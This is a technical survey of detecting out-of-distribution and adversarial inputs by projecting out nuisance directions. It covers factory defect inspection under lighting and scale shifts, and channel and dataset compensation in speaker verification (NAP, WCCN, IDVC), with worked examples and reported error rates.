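# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs by removing nuisance variation, and how the detectors hold up under distribution shift

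## What the detectors look for and why changed conditions mislead them

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning system receives a kind of input that its designers did not build it for. Manufacturing engineers call it anomaly detection, because the unusual input is a faulty product. Security systems need it too. A face-unlock feature should reject a printed photograph of the owner, and a filter in front of a language model should stop a prompt written to misuse the model. Most detectors turn each input into a single number, the anomaly score, and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. Developers usually have plenty of normal examples and few or no abnormal ones, so the score typically measures how far the new input lies from the normal examples.

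For example, a camera above a conveyor belt might photograph trays of pushpins. Each tray has fifteen compartments that should hold one pin each, and the software should flag a tray if a compartment is empty or holds two pins. Its developers trained it on photographs of correct trays under the factory's usual lamps. If a lamp fails, every photograph comes out darker. All the pins are still in place, but the photographs no longer resemble those in the training set.

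Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, simulated this situation with MVTec LOCO, a public collection of inspection photographs that includes such trays. They darkened the test pictures by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrank them by 5, 10 or 15%, as if the camera had moved back. Neither change adds or removes a part. At the strongest settings, two of the best detectors, CSAD and SALAD, gave most pictures of correct products a higher score than the median unaltered picture of a real defect. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the same kind of false alarm for new object poses and backgrounds.

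### Three kinds of input

The darkened picture of a correct tray is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and use, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y|x), stays the same (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023, *ImageNet-OOD*). A defect detector should accept such an input because the tray is still correct.

A tray with a missing pin is a new kind of input, and the detector should flag it. Researchers who work with image classifiers call this semantic shift, meaning that the picture belongs to a class absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and changes in conditions, such as lighting, as separate axes. This is useful because an input can move along both at once. For example, the detector should still flag a tray with a missing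 pin when the photograph is dark.

Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make the system err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes inputs that an attacker changes, often very slightly, so that a classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Its examples include black and white stickers that disguise a road sign from a vision system and printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition. A detector should flag these inputs too. However, the formal definition of covariate shift does not exclude them, because a stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign and the right answer has not changed. Some authors do classify adversarial changes as covariate shift. The stickers differ from a failed lamp in that someone chose them for their effect on the system.

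Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag familiar objects seen under changed conditions. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that earlier work either left such inputs out of its tests or counted them as abnormal, and they proposed that detectors should tolerate them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image detectors, takes the same view, so a blurry picture of a dog still counts as a picture of a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the opposing example of a system put into service at night, where every object is familiar but accuracy will probably suffer, and an operator would want a warning. Both positions seem right for their own purposes. Factory staff would want to know that the lamp has failed, but they would not want the detector to reject a thousand trays because of it.

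### Why distance alone cannot separate them

A neural network represents a photograph as a list of several hundred numbers, called a feature vector. (Speech and vision researchers often call it an "embedding", and language model researchers call it an "activation".) The list can be treated as a point in a space with several hundred axes. Correct trays form a cloud of points, and the detector measures how far a new point lies from the cloud. A dimmer lamp and a missing pin both move the point away, and the detector measures only how far it moved, not in which direction.

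Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a general result of this sort for any rule that reduces an input to one number. If, over some range of scores, many different normal inputs share each score, then at least two other populations of inputs, different from the normal one and from each other, have exactly the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. Making some of the inputs that share a score more common and others correspondingly rarer produces such a population, because the distribution of scores stays the same. The proof does not show that dim lamps and missing pins are among these populations, so experiments are needed to measure how often the problem occurs.

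Jaziri and colleagues tested several standard detectors on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The detectors separated the training classes well from each of a range of foreign or altered image sets. But the scores of those sets overlapped heavily with one another, so they were much less reliable for identifying which set an image came from. Harmless mirror images of the normal photographs scored close to normal, as did copies that an attack algorithm had altered to fool the classifier. A threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also have caught many of the mirror images.

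*ImageNet-OOD* gives evidence that detectors can react more strongly to harmless changes than to new kinds of object. Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes that their classifiers had never learned, using the same parent collection as the training data to keep the style of photography the same. They compared these with artistic renditions of classes the classifiers did know. At equal visual distance from the training pictures, the more recent detectors reacted more strongly to the familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. In one example, zooming a picture of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but the picture dropped by 38.4% and 39.6% in the rankings of two detectors, towards the abnormal end.

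One remedy would be to measure distance only along the directions that reveal anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the normal mean after dividing each direction by its normal spread. When they used only the components that worked best for a given set of foreign images, the share of abnormal–normal pairs ranked correctly rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best components for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, and finding them required examples of the images to be detected, which a factory does not have for future defects.

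It can, however, photograph good trays under several lamps, which makes it more practical to estimate the directions to ignore than the directions to watch.

### Removing a nuisance direction

Nuisance variation is change in the feature vector that comes from conditions irrelevant to the decision. To remove it one needs a little linear algebra. A direction is a vector of length one. A subspace is the set of all points that one can reach from the origin by moving along a few chosen directions, much as two directions span a flat sheet in a room. If the chosen directions stand at right angles to one another, they form an orthonormal basis of the subspace. Write the nuisance directions as the columns of a matrix V. The subspace they span is the nuisance subspace, and the number of columns is its rank. The projection is then

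x' = x − V Vᵀ x

In the formula, Vᵀ x contains one number for each nuisance direction, measuring how far x extends along it. Multiplying by V turns those numbers back into a full-length vector, the part of x that lies inside the nuisance subspace. Subtracting that part from x gives x' and leaves anything at right angles to the nuisance directions unchanged. The rank, or number of directions removed, is usually small. For example, *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026), an inspection method, removes 32 directions from vectors of 768 numbers.

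Many detectors start from a residual, which is the difference between an input's features and what a model of normal inputs predicts for them. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, obtained one by compressing a feature vector to the main directions in which training features vary and then expanding it again. This reconstructs familiar inputs almost exactly but not unfamiliar ones, so the length of the difference can serve as a score. The algebra resembles nuisance removal, but these directions summarise all the variation in the training data, including differences between classes, and carry no information about lighting that the training photographs never contained. Cao and colleagues combine the two operations by computing a residual r from a model of normal images and then applying the nuisance-removal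 projection to it, r' = r − V Vᵀ r.

In a small example, each residual has three numbers, and lighting affects only the first. V has a single column, (1, 0, 0), and the score is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Input | Residual | Score before | Remainder | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tray, new lighting | (3.0, 0.3, 0.1) | 3.02 | (0, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 |
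| Tray with a missing pin | (0.2, 1.5, 1.0) | 1.81 | (0, 1.5, 1.0) | 1.80 |
| Tray with a dark stain | (3.0, 0.1, 0.1) | 3.00 | (0, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 |

Before the lighting direction is removed, the correct tray scores higher than the tray with the missing pin, so any threshold that flags the defective tray also flags the correct one. After removal, the defective tray scores much higher than the correct one. Its score barely drops, because hardly any of its residual lay along the lighting direction.

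The projection deleted the direction that contained nearly all the evidence of the stain, so the stained tray, with a score of 0.14, now looks more normal than the correct one. The new score is still a single number, and the result of Jaziri and colleagues still applies to it. It still has a blind spot, but in a different place. How well removal works in practice depends on how much of the evidence for real anomalies lies along the removed directions.

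### How to measure a detector

Suppose a detector gives four normal inputs the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2, and four abnormal inputs the scores 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags one of the four normal inputs (a false positive rate of 25%) and three of the four abnormal ones (a detection rate of 75%). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches every abnormal input but raises the false positive rate to 50%.

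The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. In the example, both rates are 25% at a threshold of 0.7. With real data the two rates may never match exactly, so the usual convention, given in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025), is to average them at the threshold where they are closest.

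AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores above a randomly chosen normal one. The example has sixteen pairs of one abnormal and one normal input, and the detector orders thirteen of them correctly, so the AUROC is 81%, compared with 50% for chance.

A detector with a good AUROC under each set of conditions may still be unusable. If a dimmer lamp adds 2 to all eight scores, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC for the dim pictures alone is still 81%, but a threshold of 0.7 now rejects every correct product. If bright and dim pictures are mixed, the overall AUROC falls to 66%.

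SALAD behaves much like this. Its AUROC was 96.4% on the original photographs. It averaged 85.6% when Efe and Temizel scored each altered condition separately, and fell to 62.3% when they gave each picture a random condition. Separate thresholds for each condition could recover a good part of that loss. They would do less for CSAD, which fell from 97.7% to 75.0% within conditions and to 68.1% on the mixture. Most of CSAD's drop occurs because it ranks dark or shrunken pictures badly even against others in the same condition.

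Those alterations were digital, whereas a real dim lamp also brings sensor noise and uneven light. Detectors also do worse in tests where real conditions change. *SPARC* (2026) cites an AUROC of 99.1% for PatchCore, a widely used inspection detector, on the standard MVTec AD benchmark and 71.0% on AeBAD-S, where background, lighting and viewpoint change. The two benchmarks also differ in their products and defects, so the gap is not all due to conditions. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner comparison because it includes photographs of the same test scenes under regular and varied lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that when the lighting varied, one detector, MSFlow, lost 51.1% on a measure of how accurately it outlines defects.

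A detector can also be made to cope with changed conditions without removing nuisance variation. Efe and Temizel trained a classifier on normal pictures and on artificial defects drawn into them by an image-editing model, and did not compare inputs with normal data at test time. Its AUROC fell only from 93.2% to 92.5% on the mixture, although its training included neither darkening nor shrinking. However, it scored lower than CSAD and SALAD under the original conditions, and it required a written description of every product and a check of the edited pictures.

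Methods that remove nuisance variation keep the comparison with normal data and change what goes into it. They share four steps:

1. Estimate the nuisance directions, from normal inputs that differ in their conditions.
2. Remove those directions from the feature vector or the residual of each new input.
3. Score the remainder, for instance by its length or its Mahalanobis distance.
4. Set a threshold, commonly from the scores of normal inputs held back for the purpose, so that only a tolerable share of them would raise an alarm.

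In speaker recognition, where the conditions are microphones and telephone lines, the projection in the second step is called nuisance attribute projection.

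## Removing channel effects in speaker recognition

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. A company that recognises callers by voice, for example, compares each call with a stored recording of the customer, called the enrolment recording. A customer who enrolled on a landline may later call from a mobile phone. The handset and the line, together called the channel, alter the sound, so two recordings of one person on different phones can differ more than recordings of two people on the same phone.

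Heck and Weintraub (1997), in *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, found that the major factor in errors was a difference in handset type between enrolment and test, such as a carbon microphone in one and an electret microphone in the other, rather than a mismatch between telephone lines.

Some remedies first had to detect which type of channel a call had come through. Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell (2004) introduced nuisance attribute projection (NAP) in *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition*. NAP requires recordings of the same people speaking on several occasions, labeled by speaker, but no information about which phones they used.

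### Turning a recording into a feature vector

Recordings differ in length, but the projection needs a vector of fixed length. Systems of that period cut each recording into short overlapping frames, starting a new one about every 10 milliseconds, and described each frame's spectrum with a few dozen numbers called cepstral coefficients. One speaker's frames form a cloud of points with many clumps, which a Gaussian mixture model describes as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, typically 512 or 2,048 of them.

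A few minutes of speech is too little to fit that many clusters from scratch. Engineers therefore fit one general model to many speakers, the universal background model, and then shift its cluster centres towards each new recording. Suppose that n frames of the recording fall into a cluster with centre m, and that the average of those frames is a. The new centre is

(n a + τ m) / (n + τ)

where τ is a constant, usually between 8 and 16. If τ is 16, a cluster that receives 48 frames moves three quarters of the way to the recording's own average, and a cluster that receives none stays where it was.

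Placing all the centres end to end gives one long vector, called the supervector. For example, 512 clusters in a space of 26 coefficients give a supervector of 13,312 numbers. NAP removes channel effects from this vector.

### Estimating and removing the channel

Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, write the supervector M of a recording as

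M − M₀ = S + C

where M₀ is the supervector of the background model, S is the contribution of the speaker and C is the contribution of the channel. They assume that C always lies in a subspace of few dimensions, and they estimate that subspace in four steps:

1. Compute a supervector for every recording in the collection.
2. Average the supervectors of each speaker. Channel effects vary from call to call and tend to cancel out, so the average mostly reflects the voice.
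3. Subtract each speaker's average from that speaker's recordings. The differences, pooled over all speakers, show how recordings vary while the speaker stays the same.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions of greatest variation.

The eigenvectors become the columns of a matrix that speaker researchers call U. It does the same job as V in the projection formula given earlier. The estimated channel part of any recording is

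C = U Uᵀ (M − M₀)

and subtracting it leaves an estimate of S. The system does this to both the enrolment recording and the test recording.

In a small example, each recording has two features and M₀ is zero.

| Recording | Features | Difference from speaker's average | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, landline | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anna, mobile | (6, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ben, landline | (3, 4) | (−2, 0) | (0, 4) |
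| Ben, mobile | (7, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |

All the differences lie along the first axis, so U has the single column (1, 0). Before the projection, Anna's mobile call is 4 units from her own landline recording but only 3.2 from Ben's mobile call. Afterwards the distances are 0 and 3. The projection also removes the one-unit difference between Anna and Ben along the first axis.

The estimate depends on having recordings of each speaker over different channels. If someone always calls from the same phone, the phone's effect stays in that person's average and doesn't show up in the differences between their sessions. Campbell and Karam (2010), in *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*, give eight or more sessions per speaker as typical.

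### Why the channel might add, and in few directions

A microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. It convolves the sound with a filter, which multiplies each frequency by its own factor. Cepstral coefficients come from the logarithm of the spectrum, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The channel therefore adds an offset to the coefficients of each frame.

Vesnicer and Mihelič extend this argument from frames to clusters. They prove in an appendix that if speech and channel effects are independent and each follows a Gaussian mixture, their sum also follows a Gaussian mixture, and each of its centres is a speech centre plus a channel centre. But 512 speech clusters and four channel clusters would give 2,048 combined clusters, while the speaker model still has 512. A finite recording will not contain all of the combinations, and Vesnicer and Mihelič rely on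 the background model to fill in the missing ones. They acknowledge that nobody had yet presented explicit evidence for the linear model.

They argue that channel effects are low-dimensional. If the channel could move a supervector anywhere, it could turn one speaker's supervector into another's, and speaker recognition would be impossible. They also cite earlier measurements indicating that the covariance of channel effects has low rank.

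This makes it plausible that channel variation and speaker variation occupy different subspaces. But the projection is exact only if the subspaces are also at right angles. Putting the model into the formula for the channel part gives

U Uᵀ (S + C) = C + U Uᵀ S

because C already lies in the subspace. The extra term, U Uᵀ S, is the part of the speaker's own voice that falls along the nuisance directions, and it disappears together with the channel. In the example, it was the one unit that separated Anna from Ben.

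### Results on the 2005 evaluation

NIST runs regular evaluations in which laboratories test their systems on the same telephone conversations. Vesnicer and Mihelič used the main test from the 2005 evaluation. It has 636 target speakers, each with one five-minute enrolment recording containing about two minutes of speech. Of its 31,418 trials, 2,771 pair a target with another recording of the same person and 28,647 with a recording of someone else.

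The nuisance subspace was estimated from 4,551 recordings of 305 speakers in the 2004 evaluation, each of whom had at least eight sessions. Its rank was set to 40, in a space of 13,312 dimensions.

They tried two ways of making the decision. The first was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a boundary between the target's supervector and those of many other people, known as background speakers. The second was a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the frames of the test recording are under the target's model and under the background model.

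NAP is easy to apply with an SVM because both recordings become supervectors. In the likelihood ratio, the test recording remains a sequence of frames, so projecting only the enrolment supervector would leave the test recording uncorrected. Vesnicer and Mihelič therefore replaced the channel part of the enrolment supervector with that of the test recording, Cₜ. The enrolment supervector becomes M₀ + S + Cₜ, and both sides of the comparison have the same channel.

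The table gives the equal error rates. For each single system, it lists the lowest rate from several versions of score normalization, which rescales the scores before the system compares them with the threshold.

| Decision rule | Without channel removal | With channel removal |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Both combined | 6.7% | 4.5% |

For the SVM, the improvement means about 39 fewer false rejections and 400 fewer false acceptances. For the likelihood ratio, it means about 97 fewer false rejections and 1,000 fewer false acceptances.

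Vesnicer and Mihelič suggest that the SVM gained less because its background recordings, which came through many different channels, influence the orientation of the boundary in a way that already filters out part of the channel effect. They did not test this hypothesis separately. Karam and Campbell (2009), in *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, give a reason to think that such filtering is incomplete. With a single enrolment conversation, the classifier has no example of how the target's own recordings vary. The error rate of one SVM system fell from 5.0% with one enrolment conversation to 2.9% with three and 2.6% with eight. Karam and Campbell attribute this to the added information about variation within the speaker, although more conversations also mean more speech.

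In *Speaker Recognition with Session Variability Normalization Based on MLLR Adaptation Transforms*, Stolcke, Kajarekar and colleagues (2007) similarly found that, among three other systems, those with the highest error rates improved most. They link this to the features the systems used. Their own features were the adjustments a speech recogniser makes to suit a new speaker, which depend less on the words spoken than ordinary supervectors do. The best number of directions to remove was 15 for these features and 128 for supervectors.

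### Shrinking directions instead of deleting them

Within-class covariance normalization (WCCN) uses the same covariance matrix of same-speaker differences, but it rescales directions instead of deleting them, dividing each by its within-speaker standard deviation. Suppose two recordings differ by 2 units along each of two directions, and the within-speaker standard deviation is 5 along one and 0.5 along the other. After WCCN, the differences are 0.4 and 4. The distance between two recordings after WCCN is a Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance computed from recordings of the same speaker.

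Dividing by the spread gives an enormous weight to any direction with hardly any measured variation. Stolcke and colleagues had about 20,000 features but only 3,000 to 6,000 conversations, so a covariance matrix computed from that many conversations shows no variation in most directions. Hatch, Kajarekar and Stolcke (2006), in *Within-class covariance normalization for SVM-based speaker recognition*, dealt with this problem by applying WCCN only in a smaller space found by principal component analysis, then attaching a weighted copy of everything outside that space.

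Karam and Campbell developed a method that can either shrink nuisance directions or remove them entirely. An SVM compares two recordings by their inner product, and the method multiplies each nuisance direction's contribution to that product by 1/(1 + ξ), where ξ is an adjustable parameter. At ξ = 0 nothing changes, at ξ = 3 a quarter of the contribution remains, and as ξ grows without limit the method becomes NAP. They also tried a factor of 1/(1 + ξλ), where λ is the within-speaker variance along that direction. This shrinks the noisiest directions most and comes close to WCCN.

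Weakening the directions by unequal amounts worked better than weakening them equally, and it was less sensitive than NAP to the number of directions chosen. Deleting directions did particularly badly on a compact representation of 300 numbers, where removing 50 or 100 directions discards a sixth or a third of the space. Weakening also did better on long supervectors, where the best setting weakened 256 directions and made fewer errors than the best NAP system, which deleted 64.

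Lu, Dong and colleagues (2008) give the likely reason in *Analysis of Subspace Within-Class Covariance Normalization for SVM-based Speaker Verification*. Citing earlier work, they note that the directions with the most within-speaker variation also contain considerable information about who is speaking, especially when the collection is small relative to the number of features. This information is the term U Uᵀ S from the derivation above. On the male trials of the 2006 evaluation, their system had an equal error rate of 6.30% without compensation, 5.54% with NAP and 5.10% with WCCN. Their own variant of WCCN reached 5.03%, but its improvement over WCCN amounts to about one fewer missed speaker in 1,570 genuine trials.

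### What each method is sensitive to

Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007), in *NAP and WCCN*, compared the methods on the same features and the same SVM, and Stolcke and colleagues give the detailed figures. They varied two collections: the background speakers against whom the SVM trains, and the recordings that supply the within-speaker covariance. For each they could use older conversations, from the Switchboard and Fisher collections, or newer ones from Mixer, the source of the test recordings. They tuned the settings on the 2005 evaluation and then measured these equal error rates on the 2006 evaluation:

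| Background speakers | Source of the covariance | No removal | NAP | WCCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard and Fisher | Switchboard | 4.64% | 4.42% | 4.31% |
| Switchboard and Fisher | Mixer | 4.64% | 4.00% | 4.48% |
| Mixer | Switchboard | 4.31% | 3.83% | 3.78% |
| Mixer | Mixer | 4.31% | 3.61% | 3.60% |

Kajarekar and Stolcke conclude that NAP is more sensitive to the recordings used to estimate the covariance, and WCCN to the choice of background speakers. The table broadly supports this. With the older background speakers, taking the covariance from Mixer lowered NAP's error by 0.4 percentage points and slightly raised WCCN's. With the covariance from Mixer, changing the background speakers lowered WCCN's error by almost 0.9 points and NAP's by 0.4. However, changing the background speakers changed the error by 0.3 points even when neither method was used, so the methods don't account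 for all of the change.

The 2005 results show more clearly that the source of the nuisance directions matters. With the older background speakers, the equal error rate was 5.87% without removal, 5.91% when NAP used directions from Switchboard, and 5.47% when it used directions from Mixer. Although both collections contain telephone conversations, directions estimated in one did little for the equal error rate in the other. NIST's cost measure, which weighs the two kinds of error differently, did improve. Differences between whole collections are a separate kind of nuisance, and removing them requires a different estimate.

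WCCN had the lowest error on the 2005 trials, 5.06%, but lost that advantage on the 2006 trials. Stolcke and colleagues attribute this to over-tuning, since WCCN has more settings to adjust. With the older background speakers and a Mixer covariance, WCCN without the attached copy of the remaining directions had a 2006 error of 5.56%, compared with 4.64% for the uncompensated system and 4.48% for WCCN with the copy. The directions in which the same-speaker recordings showed no variation evidently contained much of the useful information.

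### Joint factor analysis

NAP computes a supervector, treats it as exact and projects out the channel part. Older methods infer the channel part with a statistical model. Kenny, Mihoubi and Dumouchel (2003) used such a model in *New MAP Estimators for Speaker Recognition* to halve speaker identification errors compared with training on recordings from several channels.

Joint factor analysis, which developed from this work, splits a supervector into a speaker part, a channel part and a residual. The speaker and channel parts each have their own subspace and probability distribution, and the system infers both together from the recording. If either part could explain a change in the features, the model divides the change between them according to how much each usually varies, whereas NAP assigns everything inside the nuisance subspace to the channel.

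The model needs more data and computation because it has to learn how speakers differ as well as how channels do. Campbell and Karam tested a weighted form of NAP with 64 directions on the 2008 evaluation and obtained an equal error rate of 5.86%, compared with 5.71% for a published system with joint factor analysis. Their compensation and comparison took 8% of the computing time. The figures suggest that the simple projection loses little accuracy, but they do not isolate the effect of the channel model, because the two systems came from different laboratories and differed in other respects.

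Joint factor analysis does not separate voice and channel completely either. Kanagasundaram and colleagues (2013) report that Dehak and colleagues found some speaker information in the channel part. This led to the i-vector, a shorter feature vector that keeps speaker and channel variation together in one space. Engineers then apply WCCN, NAP or a similar method to the i-vector.

### From verifying speakers to detecting anomalies

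The estimation procedure carries over to anomaly detection almost unchanged. *Subspace and Graph Methods to Leverage Auxiliary Data* (Karam, 2011) describes it generally as finding the variation within a class, and gives illumination in face recognition as another example. A factory could follow the same four steps by photographing several hundred correct trays, each under several lamps. It would need no defective trays and no record of which lamp was on. The speaker results suggest that the photographs should come from the same cameras and production lines as the future inputs, since NAP's performance depended so much on the data used to estimate the nuisance directions.

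A verification system compares a new recording with an earlier one of a particular person, whereas a defect detector has no earlier photograph of the tray it is inspecting, so it compares the tray with correct trays in general. The errors still correspond. Rejecting a customer who has changed phones is like rejecting a good tray under a new lamp, and accepting an impostor is like passing a defective tray.

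However, the impostors in these evaluations were other speakers, and the training collections contain hundreds of other speakers. Engineers can therefore measure how much people differ along a direction before removing it. Lu and colleagues describe a variant, discriminant NAP, that chooses directions with high variation within speakers and low variation between them. Engineers can also use trials with known impostors to decide how many directions to remove. A factory can't do either for future defects because it has no examples of them. The fall from 7.5% to 6.1% is evidence that the deleted directions held more channel variation than useful information about identity, but it can't be used to estimate how much the effects of lighting and defects overlap.

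The physical arguments are also specific to speech. The channel adds to cepstral coefficients because they are computed from the logarithm of the spectrum, but a change of lamp need not add a fixed kind of vector to the features of an image network. A shadow can also look very much like a stain, whereas a telephone cannot turn one person's voice into another's.

The procedure also removes more than the channel effects it was meant to remove. One person's calls differ in mood, speaking style and choice of words as well as in channel. Shriberg, Kajarekar and Scheffer (2009), in *Does Session Variability Compensation in Speaker Recognition Model Intrinsic Variation*, tested this kind of compensation on recordings in which speakers varied their voices while the channel was tightly controlled. It worked remarkably well, even though the compensation had been learned from a different collection.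 This helps when the goal is to recognise a person who is tired or speaking loudly. It could be harmful in a factory. If the pins move between photographs of the same tray, the procedure will treat their position as nuisance, and a misplaced pin will become harder to detect.

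## Removing differences between datasets in speaker recognition

Nuisance attribute projection worked best when engineers estimated the channel directions from the same collection as the test calls. A company about to introduce caller recognition in a new country can't do this, because it has no calls from there yet. Vaquero (2012) pointed out in *Dataset shift in PLDA based speaker verification* that a large matched collection cannot always be obtained in real applications. But the company probably has recordings from several other places and telephone networks, and those recordings differ from one another.

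*Inter dataset variability compensation for speaker recognition* (Aronowitz, 2014) presents a method, called IDVC, for removing differences between datasets. The developer divides the available recordings into subsets, treats the differences between subsets as a sample of the shifts to expect in future data, and projects those differences out. This can only work if the shift in new data resembles the differences between the subsets.

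### The 2013 domain adaptation challenge

A 2013 workshop at Johns Hopkins University provided the test and two training collections: Switchboard, with 33,039 recordings of 3,114 speakers, and Mixer, with 36,470 recordings of 3,790 speakers. The test calls came from NIST's 2010 evaluation and made up 7,169 genuine trials and 408,956 impostor trials. Only Mixer resembles the test calls. According to *Recursive Whitening Transformation for Speaker Recognition on Language Mismatched Condition* (Shon, Mun and Ko, 2017), Switchboard consists mostly of landline calls and the test set mostly of mobile calls.

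Participants in the original challenge could adapt their systems with Mixer recordings that had no speaker labels. For instance, Garcia-Romero, McCree and colleagues used a Switchboard system to group the recordings into presumed speakers, then updated the system with those groups (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for I-Vector Speaker Recognition*, 2014). Aronowitz's stricter version, the domain robustness task, forbids any use of Mixer, even to compute an average.

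Each recording became an i-vector of 600 numbers. The system compared i-vectors with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which models an i-vector φ as

φ = μ + s + c

where μ is the centre of all i-vectors, s is the speaker's contribution and c is everything that varies between recordings of one speaker. The contributions s and c have covariance matrices B (between speakers) and W (within speakers). The score compares how probable two i-vectors are if they share the same s with how probable they are if they don't.

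*Dataset Shift Compensation in Machine Learning* (Aronowitz, 2016), a patent application that describes both versions of IDVC, reports an equal error rate of 2.41% when μ, B and W were estimated from the labeled Mixer recordings, and 8.20% when they were estimated from Switchboard. Both systems used the same i-vector extractor, which the workshop organisers had trained on Switchboard, so the gap comes entirely from the later stages.

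Much of the error comes from μ, the average that the system subtracts from every i-vector. When Aronowitz kept Switchboard's B and W but centred the evaluation recordings on their own average, the error fell to 3.96%. A wrong centre raises the error so much because the system scales every i-vector to length one after subtracting it. Suppose the i-vectors of two different speakers should be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the new telephone network adds an offset of (0, 0, 3) that the system fails to subtract, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.9, which makes the two speakers look alike.

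In the domain robustness task, the developer doesn't know the new offset and has to guess the directions in which it might lie.

### Removing differences between subset averages

The original version of IDVC has four steps:

1. Divide the development recordings into subsets with similar conditions. Aronowitz took the six releases of Switchboard and split each by gender, which gave 12 subsets.
2. Average the i-vectors in each subset.
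3. Apply principal component analysis to the averages. The resulting directions form the nuisance subspace. Twelve averages can differ along at most 11 directions.
4. Remove these directions from every i-vector, in training and in use, and train PLDA on the remainder.

This method uses the same projection as nuisance attribute projection, but it finds what to remove by comparing averages over different people rather than several recordings of one person. Each subset contained about 260 speakers, enough for individual voices largely to cancel out, so the method needs no speaker labels. It lowered the error from 8.20% to 3.75%.

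*Domain Adaptation via Within-Class Covariance Correction in I-Vector Based Speaker Recognition Systems* (Glembek, Ma and colleagues, 2014) explains why methods based on differences between recordings of the same speaker miss differences between datasets. If no speaker appears in more than one dataset, differences between datasets look like differences between speakers, so a system trained to emphasise whatever distinguishes speakers will also emphasise whatever distinguishes the datasets.

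Their own remedy changes linear discriminant analysis (LDA) rather than the i-vectors. LDA keeps the directions along which speakers differ most relative to the variation within each speaker. They computed the covariance of the dataset averages, multiplied it by ten and added it to the within-speaker covariance. The directions along which datasets differ then had so much apparent within-speaker variation that LDA dropped them. On the women's trials of the 2013 challenge, this cut the error from 9.94% to 5.04% using Switchboard alone. IDVC cut the error of Aronowitz's system from 9.75% to 4.00% on women's trials, though the two systems differ in other ways.

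Glembek and colleagues also tried their correction on speech sent through noisy communication channels, with much less encouraging results. They trained on six channels, with many of the same speakers on each, and tested on another. The error was 6.26% on the training channels and 14.87% on the new one. Correcting for differences among the training channels lowered the error on the new channel only to 14.85%. The ordinary within-speaker covariance already covered those differences, and knowing them evidently helped little with the new channel. Adding the average of two hours of unlabeled speech from the new channel lowered the error to 12.24%.

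A manufacturer opening a new plant would face the same uncertainty. It could average the features of correct trays from each existing plant and remove the differences between those averages, without photographing any tray twice. But this may help very little if the existing plants differ in their lamps and the new one differs in its camera.

### Removing differences in spread

Two datasets can have the same average i-vector but differ in how much their i-vectors vary. *Compensating Inter-Dataset Variability in PLDA Hyper-Parameters for Robust Speaker Recognition* (Aronowitz, 2014) therefore extends IDVC to the covariance matrices W and B.

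Write Wᵢ for the within-speaker covariance of subset i. The procedure starts by rescaling the space so that the average of the Wᵢ becomes the identity matrix. Within-speaker variance, averaged over the subsets, is then one in every direction. Along a unit vector v, the variance in subset i is vᵀ Wᵢ v. Since these numbers average one, their own variance across n subsets is

(1/n) Σ (vᵀ Wᵢ v)² − 1

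A large value means that the subsets disagree about how much a single speaker varies along v. To find such directions, Aronowitz takes the leading eigenvectors of

Ω = (1/n) Σ Wᵢ²

These maximise vᵀ Ω v. The patent application treats this as the same problem, but the two criteria are equal only if v is an eigenvector of every Wᵢ. Otherwise vᵀ Ω v − 1 is larger, because it also includes differences between the subsets in how v correlates with other directions. It seems reasonable to remove those differences as well.

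Suppose there are two subsets, landline and mobile. Within-speaker variance along one direction is 1.8 in the landline subset and 0.2 in the mobile subset. Along a second direction, it is 1.1 and 0.9. If the directions are uncorrelated, the criterion is 0.64 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the procedure removes the first. Along that direction, a gap of two units is ordinary between two calls from the same landline speaker but would be very unusual between two calls from the same mobile speaker, so a single PLDA model cannot score the gap correctly for both.

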